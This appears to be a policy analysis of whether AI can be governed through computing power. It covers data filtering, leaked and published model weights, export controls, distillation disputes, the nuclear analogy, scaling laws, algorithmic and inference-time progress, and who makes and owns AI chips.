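Customer checks look the most practical, since vendors are identifiable businesses and their sales leave records. The other measures mostly bind developers who are willing to comply or whom a regulator has already found. A dishonest developer with the list of canary tokens could use it to find the hazardous pages. The reporting duty also needs a rule for who must report. Hausenloy and colleagues point to SB 1047, a California bill that used training compute and cost, so their scheme would partly depend on measuring compute.

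Hausenloy and colleagues also argue that scarcity could make data easier to control, because developers may exhaust the supply of public text between 2026 and 2032. But they overstate how fast the need for data grows when they write that it rises roughly linearly with compute. By the 6ND rule, a developer who enlarges the model and the dataset in equal proportion needs only ten times the data for a hundred times the compute. Synthetic data, meaning training examples generated by another model, are a bigger problem for the proposal, as they acknowledge, because a developer can produce such data privately without involving a vendor.

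### Small models with the right data

Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, criticise rules based on compute for missing small models trained on specific data. Their example is image segmentation, or marking out the objects in a picture, which people can use to assess damaged buildings or to select targets. On a standard test, UniLSeg, a model with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 out of 100, while Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4.

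The two models also differ in design and purpose, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data, and it's not very surprising that a specialized model beat a general one. But it does support the narrower point that a regulator who watches only the largest training runs will miss some capable systems. Sastry and colleagues accept this too, and give AlphaFold 2 as their example.

Gupta and colleagues show that data matter, but not that anyone can govern them. If a small dataset can make a small model dangerous, both the dataset and the training are easy to hide. Their argument weakens the case for compute governance but gives little support to data governance.

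### What filtering did to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot provided a useful measurement of data filtering in October 2026, when it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro. It planned to publish the weights, so it first removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. It then compared the result with a version trained on everything, using an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

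| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Filtering raised the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but this reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. Anyone who wanted a better hacking model could also download DeepSeek's.

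The effect may have been small because hacking overlaps with ordinary programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, across hundreds of kinds of tasks. A model that has learned to find and fix software flaws has presumably also learned much about exploiting them. Filtering might work better for a subject further from everyday work, such as engineering a biological virus.

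Moonshot could make these cuts because it held the data, ran the training and could test both versions. A foreign government that wanted the same cuts would have had to persuade Moonshot to make them, and would then have needed access to the training data to check that it had.

### When owners of data have leverage

Some owners can use data to bargain. The Substack writer guywj, in *How to Leverage Data as an AI Chokepoint*, distinguishes a stock of data, which a developer needs only once, from a flow, which it needs continually. Ukraine lets American companies train on millions of combat videos from drones but doesn't let them take the files away. Footage from 2023 is of limited use against the electronic warfare of 2025, so the companies keep needing new footage, and one centre in the defence ministry can change the terms of access or end it.

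Few datasets meet both conditions. Britain's health records come from a single national service and grow every day, but a developer might learn so much from one bulk copy that losing the updates wouldn't matter for years. Factories constantly produce new sensor readings, but thousands of companies hold them. Pre-training uses mostly text that has already accumulated, and much of it is public.

Copyright also gives owners some power over data, but it usually takes effect after the data has been copied. In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries. Authors sued in 2024. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each eligible book, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) in The Rio Times.

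The settlement is large enough to change how a company obtains its next dataset. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models, and the settlement did not affect other people's copies of the files. The plaintiffs were fortunate that the defendant was a rich company under the jurisdiction of an American court.

The medium rating for the excludability of data is about right for private records and controlled flows. For public text, low would be closer.

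### Leaked and published weights

In February 2023 Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of LLaMA, the first model in its Llama series. Within about a week somebody had posted them publicly, and Meta could not get the copies back. In January 2024 a customer's employee leaked a model made by the French developer Mistral. In both cases the developer had already given the file to outsiders. Companies seem to have protected their weights better when they kept them on their own servers and sold only the model's outputs. One sign of this is how much effort rivals put into copying those outputs.

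Developers chose to publish most of the weights now in circulation. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reported that Moonshot released all 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3 under a restrictive licence. Nobody can recall the model now, even though, according to TechInformed, British and American government evaluators had found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

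Published weights also cross borders easily. Fortune reports that the American company Cursor used an earlier Kimi model to help build its coding agent, and that Thinking Machines, another American developer, used one to generate early training data.

The newest models are so large that most people would have to rent chips to run them, which restores a little control. At two bytes per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 5.6 terabytes, which fits on a few portable drives, so almost anyone can keep a copy. Holding it in memory would take 70 H100s, compared with eleven for Llama 3.1-405B. Even at half a byte per weight, Kimi K3 would need about 18.

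### An export control that nobody enforced

The United States briefly controlled the export of model weights. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security created ECCN 4E091, a classification for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. (An ECCN is a code that exporters use to determine which licensing rules apply.) The classification exempted weights that a developer had already published. It was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that mainly concerned chips.

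In May 2025, under a new administration, the bureau announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. It formally removed 4E091 in November 2026, in a rule that also tightened controls on chips (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

This episode doesn't show whether export controls on model weights would work, because the government never tried to make them work. It dropped the control because industry and allies had objected to the Diffusion Rule as a whole, not because weights had proved ungovernable. Still, when officials rebuilt the system, they kept and extended the controls on hardware and left weights out.

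### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely do this to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor can also distill a company's model without obtaining its weights.

In September 2026 the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.AI, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that the companies extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges. The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers, and used resellers called "transfer stations" to get around geographic restrictions. When a provider blocked one route, their software allegedly switched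 to another.

China's commerce ministry called US claims about AI distillation groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use the technique (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

The agencies' strongest claim, that distillation forms the core of these companies' strategy, is hard to reconcile with Moonshot's published work on efficiency, though a company could easily distill models and work on efficiency too. At least one detail also looks wrong, because the agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

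Kimi K3's uneven abilities offer some indirect evidence. It did well on general tests but badly at hacking. On 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the most cyber-capable comparison models did so on an average of 20. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 largely on Claude's answers. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have contained little on the subject.

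If this is right, Anthropic influenced a rival's training data without any legal power over it. The influence didn't last long, since within about three months Moonshot had a model that solved 90.5% of the tasks on its own hacking test.

American companies are trying to make distillation harder. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced a feature that prevents users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The security agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage and giving suspected copiers subtly altered answers.

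The government has moved more slowly. As of October it had not put the companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

The technical measures may be having some effect. Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, and The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. This is one anonymous source's account of one model, and Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime.

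Distillation at this scale takes millions of requests to a service run by the original developer, who can track usage and refuse customers, much as a cloud company can with chips. Whoever copies the model also needs chips to train the new one. Neither limit applies to published weights, which anyone can download and keep.

Sastry and colleagues' medium rating for the excludability of trained models therefore combines closed weights, which should be rated at least medium, with published weights, which should be rated low. Once weights are published, they cannot be made closed again. The high rating for the concentration of the trained-model supply chain looks out of date. The agencies' advisory alone names six Chinese developers and four American families of models, whereas only one company builds the most advanced lithography machines.

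### The comparison with uranium

Supporters of compute governance can also point to governments' decades of success in controlling the material for nuclear weapons. Sastry and colleagues compare this material with compute in an appendix to their paper. Miners dig up uranium ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants raise the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and data centres use the chips to train AI models. Both processes are slow and expensive, and outsiders can potentially monitor them at several stages.

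The comparison with nuclear material explains why supporters of compute governance emphasize counting chips. Nuclear inspectors keep accounts of who holds material, where it goes and how it is used. Analysts use a country's enrichment capacity to estimate its "breakout time", the shortest time in which it could produce enough material for one weapon. They can similarly use chip counts to estimate how quickly a developer could finish a training run of a given size.

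The supply of compute is more concentrated than the supply of dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of those goods, while some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company.

Most of the physical differences make uranium easier to control than AI chips. Uranium is radioactive, so border guards can detect it and inspectors can check its composition from its emissions, while chips emit no such signal. Sastry and colleagues note that chips are more like centrifuges than uranium because they do the processing. A chip that has finished one training run can start another the next day.

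Inspectors can also measure uranium's enrichment to distinguish civilian from military use. Most reactor fuel is enriched to below 5%, while weapons material is usually enriched to around 90%. By contrast, no measurement of a chip could reveal whether its owner plans to run a chatbot, a drug-discovery program or a cyberattack. Companies buy AI chips mostly for commercial work, so controlling them affects far more legitimate business than controlling highly enriched uranium does.

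The quantity needed also changes much faster for chips than for enriched uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb. That figure is fairly stable because it depends on physics, but the number of chips needed for a given AI capability keeps falling.

Published weights are the most serious difference between AI and nuclear weapons. Information about bomb design has spread, but bombs are still hard to build because they require fissile material. Someone who downloads a model gets the product of all the compute used to train it, without needing the chips to train it themselves.

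Sastry and colleagues see the nuclear system as a proof of concept, since the world has produced a lot of nuclear power without any nuclear terrorism. They concede that governments built it piecemeal over decades, often after crises, and that North Korea got around it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses the same comparison to argue for an international AI agency backed by an agreement on chips, though it acknowledges that governments need not commit to either soon.

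The nuclear analogy is a good argument for keeping records of large stocks of chips, which governments could use to work out who is able to train a frontier model and how quickly. But it is a poor guide to how long controls would last, because a chip inspector would have to keep lowering the threshold, while a nuclear inspector can use much the same one for decades. A chip inspector also could not take back a model that somebody had already published.

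## Statistical evidence: how far AI capability depends on computing power

Counting chips is worthwhile only if the number of chips limits what a developer can build. Researchers have studied the link between compute and capability by training many models of different sizes under controlled conditions and by comparing models that companies have already released.

### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is an equation that researchers fit to the results of controlled training experiments. It predicts the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in a text. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the loss on that token is −ln p, which is close to zero when p is near 1 and becomes very large as p approaches zero. Researchers average this loss over a large body of text.

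Kaplan and colleagues, whose paper also supplied the 6ND rule, found that the loss L falls with training compute C as a power law, provided the developer divides the compute sensibly between a larger model and more data:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α

C₀ is a constant, and α, which sets how steeply the loss falls, was about 0.05. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a fall of 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. The returns diminish quickly, but regularly enough that a developer can fit the curve on small models and estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it. Sastry and colleagues note that later experiments revised the shape of the curve but still found strong returns to scale.

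The loss is an average over every kind of text, so it is a poor guide to particular skills. Performance on a single task can stay near zero through several increases in scale and then jump. Some researchers attribute these jumps to the scoring. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right 80% of the time, it gets the whole answer right about 11% of the time. At 95% per digit, it gets the whole answer right about 60% of the time, so a steady improvement in accuracy per digit can look like a sudden jump in the score. Others reply that people need the whole answer, and that nobody knows in advance which smooth measure will predict success at a given task. This reply matters more to a regulator, who wants to know whether a model can help someone make a weapon and can't tell that from a forecast of its loss.

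### How fast training compute has grown

Sastry and colleagues reported in 2024 that training compute had grown 350-million-fold in thirteen years, or about 4.5 times a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a similar rate for frontier language models of five times a year since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months. Most of this growth comes from spending. Training costs have risen by a factor of 3.5 a year, while the performance bought by each dollar spent on AI chips has risen by a factor of about 1.5 a year.

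The evidence for the last two years is thinner, because developers publish less. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, thirteen times as many as Llama 3.1-405B. Training compute hasn't grown smoothly. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less of it for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

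There is also reason to expect training compute to grow more slowly. Developers have been making each year's training runs about 1.4 times as long as the last year's, which has supplied roughly a third of the growth. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that developers will reach this limit around 2027.

Chip supply is growing more slowly than training compute, too. The total computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. A few developers can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its output. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Within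 five years they would hold about 80%. After that, the whole industry would have to more than double its investment every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion, for them to keep quadrupling their compute.

### How much of the improvement comes from compute

Compute and capability have both risen, but so has almost everything else in the field. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate the causes. They analyzed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Their regression attributes each score to the model's training compute, release period and developer, and the remainder to the individual model.

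A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to take a model from 50% to 69% accuracy. Between early 2023 and late 2024, methods shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5. But the compute used for the best models grew by a far larger factor, and Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of frontier performance to compute.

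Compute mattered much less among ordinary models. Over the whole sample, it explained only 32% of the variation in scores. Two models from the same company could differ more than fortyfold in compute efficiency. The compute a major developer needed to reach a low fixed score (15% after adjusting for guessing) fell fiftyfold.

The frontier result probably overstates the role of compute. Mertens and colleagues report a nearly 5,000-fold rise in training compute from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. By the 6ND rule, Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10^23 operations, so GPT-4.5 would have taken about 4 × 10^27, eight times Epoch AI's figure for the largest known run. OpenAI has never published the real number. If it is lower, compute would still be the largest single cause of the improvement, but its share would be smaller. The data also end before most reasoning models appeared, and 6ND leaves out post-training.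 Still, it is plausible that the developer with the most compute tends to have the best model, and that a modest difference in compute is a poor guide to which of two ordinary models is better.

### Algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress means improving methods so that a given capability takes less compute. Researchers usually express it as a yearly factor. If the factor is three, a developer can match last year's model with a third of the compute.

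Estimates of that factor vary enormously:

- *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts it at about 1.6 with the data and the size of the model held fixed.
- A widely used 2024 analysis of 231 language models found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a factor of about 2.7 a year, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports.
- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6.
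- Anson Ho, who reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, guesses 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that worries about human extinction from AI, gets about 60 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The lowest leaves out better training data, which Ho thinks may account for most of the gains. The highest tracks the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute, and some low-compute models depend heavily on models that took much more compute to train. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and took 3% as much compute to train, not counting the compute used to train the original.

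The data are also poor. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, this comparison implies that training becomes five times more compute-efficient each month, or an implausible 244 million times (5^12) each year.

Some algorithmic improvements bring their full benefit only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a study led by Hans Gundlach, compared modern Transformers with LSTMs, the older design they replaced. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continued to 10^23, the advantage would exceed 20,000-fold, but the experiments stopped several orders of magnitude short of that scale.

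If Gundlach's result holds at larger scales, it strengthens the case for compute governance, because a group with few chips could read about the best methods and still gain little from them. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cautions that developers may have found methods that suit large scales because they were working at large scales, and that people short of chips might look for different ones. Gains from better data and distillation are also easier for small developers to use.

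### Access and performance

Better algorithms help all developers, including those with the most chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two consequences. Under the "access effect", a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Under the "performance effect", a given budget buys a better model, so the richest developers move further ahead in absolute terms.

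One model defines performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money spent, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both functions improve over time, f_h through cheaper chips and f_a through better algorithms. Either improvement raises the performance a given budget can buy and lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance.

Suppose the leading developer trains with 10^26 operations today and quadruples that each year, while the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. In three years, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 3.7 × 10^24 (10^26 ÷ 27), and the leader will be training with 6.4 × 10^27 (10^26 × 64), more than 1,700 times as much. A regulator who watches only the largest runs will still see the best models first but will miss many developers who can reproduce today's best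 models.

How quickly those developers appear depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. The table applies several of the estimates above to the same capability, at 30% utilisation and the price of $5.60 per H100-hour quoted earlier:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after three years | Rental cost | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 2.4 × 10^25 | $128 million | 2.6 years |
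| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | $19 million | 144 days |
| 10-fold | 10^23 | $520,000 | 4 days |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^20 | $2,400 | 26 minutes |

The last row is hard to believe because a trend drawn from models that set records for low cost probably can't continue for three years from any starting point. Even the difference between threefold and tenfold is enough to put training a model within reach of a university department rather than only a well-funded company. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if progress continued until a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

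Pilz and colleagues conclude that large developers will usually discover dangerous capabilities first, and that overseeing those developers gives governments and companies time to test the models and build defences. Their model is conceptual, and they make no claim about the slopes of its curves. They also describe conditions in which the leader's advantage matters less. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute barely improves them. Some dangerous skills may have a similar ceiling. If a model can already guide someone through making a particular pathogen, someone else having a better model doesn't remove that danger, and in biology attack may be much easier than defence.

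Published weights shorten the delay further. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. Algorithmic progress alone, at any plausible rate, would give a regulator much more time.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, became the best-known example of a strong model trained with modest compute. It is a mixture of experts with 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of what Meta had used for Llama 3.1-405B, a model of roughly similar ability. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million chip-hours for the run and valued them at $5.6 million. The operation count is consistent with the reported chip-hours, since together they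 imply that each chip ran at a plausible rate of about a third of its peak speed.

In January 2025, after DeepSeek had built its reasoning model R1 on top of V3, many investors concluded that AI would need far fewer chips than they had thought, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Others replied that the $5.6 million DeepSeek had reported for training V3 covered only the final run. DeepSeek itself had said that the figure left out earlier research and experiments.

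People also disagreed about whether V3 was a break with the trend. It looks like one next to Llama, which was only five months older, but Llama was easy to beat on efficiency because Meta had chosen a conventional design that uses every weight for every token. GPT-4 is a fairer comparison. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that it took 2 × 10^25 operations to train, six times as many as V3, and it came out 21 months earlier. That implies that the computing power needed fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, or somewhat more, since V3 was the better model. Ho likewise thinks ordinary progress helps explain how quickly DeepSeek caught up with OpenAI's o1, especially if DeepSeek distilled other companies' models.

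On this reading, V3 was an example of the access effect, and it came when expected. It showed that a developer could match a frontier model from the year before using well under 10^25 operations. DeepSeek still needed about 2,000 data-centre chips for nearly two months to train it, so V3 hardly showed that chips had stopped mattering.

### Narrow models that need little compute

Some models may be dangerous without a large training run. AlphaFold 2, the protein model, took little compute to train, and a user needs only a handful of inferences to benefit from it. Sastry and colleagues imagine a successor, trained on biological data, that could identify new pathogens with equally little compute. They accept that compute governance could not reliably cover the hardware used to train or run such a model.

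The 2023 US executive order tried to address this by setting a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. A hundred H100s could finish a run of 10^23 operations in 39 days. Cluster size is a reasonable warning sign at 10^26 operations, but at 10^23 a regulator has to find out what the training data contain, which chip counts can't show.

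### How developers divide their compute

Training runs account for only part of what frontier developers do with their chips. Epoch AI published estimates in September 2026 for the five developers it believes have the most compute. Reported figures allow a rough division by use for only two of them:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | Division in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | About half research and training, half inference |
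| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Not known |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Mostly research and training |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Not known |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Not known |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the division for Anthropic in terms of spending. It bases the company's total mainly on an estimate that Anthropic has about 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, which comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because both companies also use AI chips for advertising and recommendations, and Google rents many to other companies.

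OpenAI's total grew about seventeenfold in two years, and growth has continued since. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

These figures complicate any rule about single training runs. A run of 10^26 operations would occupy all of such a developer's chips for only a few days, so it is a small fraction of the developer's total computing for the year. Experiments take up much of the rest, and thresholds for finished models do not directly limit them.

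### Compute spent on answers

Reasoning models gave developers another way to improve performance. Instead of training a larger model, they can let an existing one work longer on each question. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, published two versions of an argument that this changes AI governance. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* came out in February 2025, and *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* revised several of its conclusions that October.

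The February version estimates, as a rule of thumb, that a tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase (0.7 orders of magnitude) in pre-training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform almost as well as one trained with 10^27. It could fall far below a legal threshold and still have the capabilities the threshold was meant to address. The effect varies by task and is strongest for problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Many techniques stop helping after a certain point.

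The same shift makes the chips that run a model more important. If each answer takes 100 times as much compute, a developer can run only a hundredth as many copies on the same hardware. Someone who steals or downloads the weights doesn't need the compute to train the model, but still needs compute to run it. A government that influences who gets large amounts of inference compute could therefore gain some control over deployment, even of published models, while its control over training weakens.

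Ord is less hopeful about using that control. Inference doesn't require one enormous site, so more companies can provide it from more places. In the October version, Ord expects customer checks, data-centre monitoring and chip export controls to become less effective at limiting the spread of AI. Inference is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. And the cost only restrains people who want a great many answers. The October version adds that a thief who wanted one set of instructions for a chemical weapon could afford to let the model think for a long time.

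The two versions differ most on thresholds. The February version describes inference scaling as "breaking" the strategy of governing AI through thresholds, while the October version says only that it would "complicate" the strategy. The later version says that regulators need not abandon thresholds, because models with a lot of training compute also benefit from extra inference and will probably remain the most capable. It also suggests testing what models can do with a large inference budget. The October position is better supported, because extra inference makes it harder to distinguish a model just under a threshold from one just over it but doesn't remove the larger model's advantage.

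Developers can also use inference compute during training, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero, its program for the board game Go. The program chose moves by calling its neural network thousands of times to search ahead, trained the network to reach similar conclusions without the search, and then searched again with the improved network. After 40 days it had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, while the best human players were rated in the low 3,000s. If this method worked as well for language models, the compute would count towards the training total, but a company could develop much more capable models internally before anyone outside noticed. As of October 2025, Ord had seen no sign that any developer had achieved this.

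### AI systems that do AI research

AI systems now carry out part of the research that produces better algorithms. If they greatly reduced the compute needed for that research, chips would become a weaker constraint.

AI already seems to speed up some of the work. Epoch AI found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. But this measures programming output and doesn't show whether research now needs less compute.

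Suppose an AI system chose experiments so well that researchers could learn as much with half the compute. This would have both effects that Pilz and colleagues describe. A group with 1,000 chips could do research that used to take 2,000, and a company with a million chips could do research that used to take two million. If companies kept their best research models to themselves, the gap between them and everyone else would widen.

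Whether automated research could eventually improve AI without more chips depends on how much each additional unit of research raises efficiency. If doubling all the research ever done more than doubles efficiency, AI systems could keep speeding up their own improvement on fixed hardware. Ho finds that published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. The estimates also don't account for the possibility that much past progress came from scaling up a few methods that work best in large runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* analyzes an extreme version of this possibility, in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them, so progress stops when compute stops growing. After reviewing the evidence, Ho thinks runaway improvement from software alone is less likely than he did before, though still possible. Researchers at the leading companies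 report that many ideas look good in small experiments but fail in large ones, and an automated researcher would need a large cluster to identify the ones that fail.

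## Industry data: who makes and owns AI chips

Frontier developers need large numbers of chips for experiments and final training runs, so a government that wants to use chips as a lever has to know who makes and holds them. Few companies do either, but concentration varies considerably along the supply chain, as does the time a rival would need to enter the market.

### Making a chip

Factories use lithography machines to print circuits on silicon discs called wafers. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. ASML spent about two decades making them reliable enough for factories. China has the strongest motive to build its own, but Epoch AI doesn't expect it to succeed until after 2030. In the meantime, Chinese factories use older deep ultraviolet machines. These can print fairly fine circuits if the factory exposes each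 layer several times, but the extra exposures slow production, raise costs and add chances for error.

Nvidia and most other chip designers own no factories and send their designs to a foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% (85 to 95%) of the world's most advanced capacity. Its share of all contract chipmaking, which includes much simpler chips, reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and SMIC, China's leading foundry, had 5.4%, according to *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026). Both articles use the same data from the research firm TrendForce.

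SMIC's progress gives an idea of how long a rival would need to catch up with TSMC. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is using for its new Rubin chips. Foundries name their processes by a nominal size in nanometres, with lower numbers for denser circuits. SMIC's process is in the 5-to-7-nanometre class, which TSMC reached between 2018 and 2020. SMIC is therefore six to eight years behind, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its twofold lead in density through 2030.

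A fast processor also needs fast memory beside it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked memory chips, and nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Micron's HBM revenue was almost $2 billion in the quarter to August 2025, when the whole market was worth roughly $9 billion a quarter by Epoch AI's estimates, so the two Korean companies had nearly four-fifths of it. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that Chinese producers are about two generations behind and that none of them was yet making HBM in volume in late November 2026.

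Packaging joins the processor and the memory on a silicon base with very fine wiring. Virtually all high-end AI chips go through CoWoS, TSMC's version of this packaging. TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, and analysts expected 90,000 to 110,000 by the end of 2026. Other companies offer similar packaging, so a rival would probably need years rather than decades to catch up, mostly to reach TSMC's scale and keep the failure rate down.

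### Designing one

Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Nvidia supplied more than 90% of data-centre GPUs. That figure is now history as a description of AI chips in general, because it leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* includes them in its figures for the last quarter of 2025:

| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped | Share |
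|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

Nvidia's share is still 93% if one counts only Nvidia and AMD, the two main sellers of data-centre GPUs. Nvidia has lost little market share to other GPU makers, and its strongest competitors are its own customers.

Cloud companies have a good reason to compete with Nvidia. Epoch AI cites an analyst's estimate that a Trainium2, Amazon's own AI chip, costs Amazon about $4,000. On paper, it has two-thirds the speed of an Nvidia H100, which sells for more than $20,000.

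Chip design is easier to enter than lithography, but it still takes years. Google began using its TPUs in 2015. Cambricon, a Chinese designer founded in 2016, sold only about 25,000 of its main AI chip in 2024 and 110,000 in 2025. A new designer probably needs most of a decade to reach volume sales, and even then it needs a foundry to make its chips.

### Who owns the chips

A few very large companies own most AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the computing power it tracks at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. TPUs accounted for almost 4 million of those. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, and their share had been falling.

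All of the five companies except Meta rent chips to others. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI gets it mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon. This helps regulators because the five companies have records covering most of the world's AI compute, including much of what the leading independent developers use.

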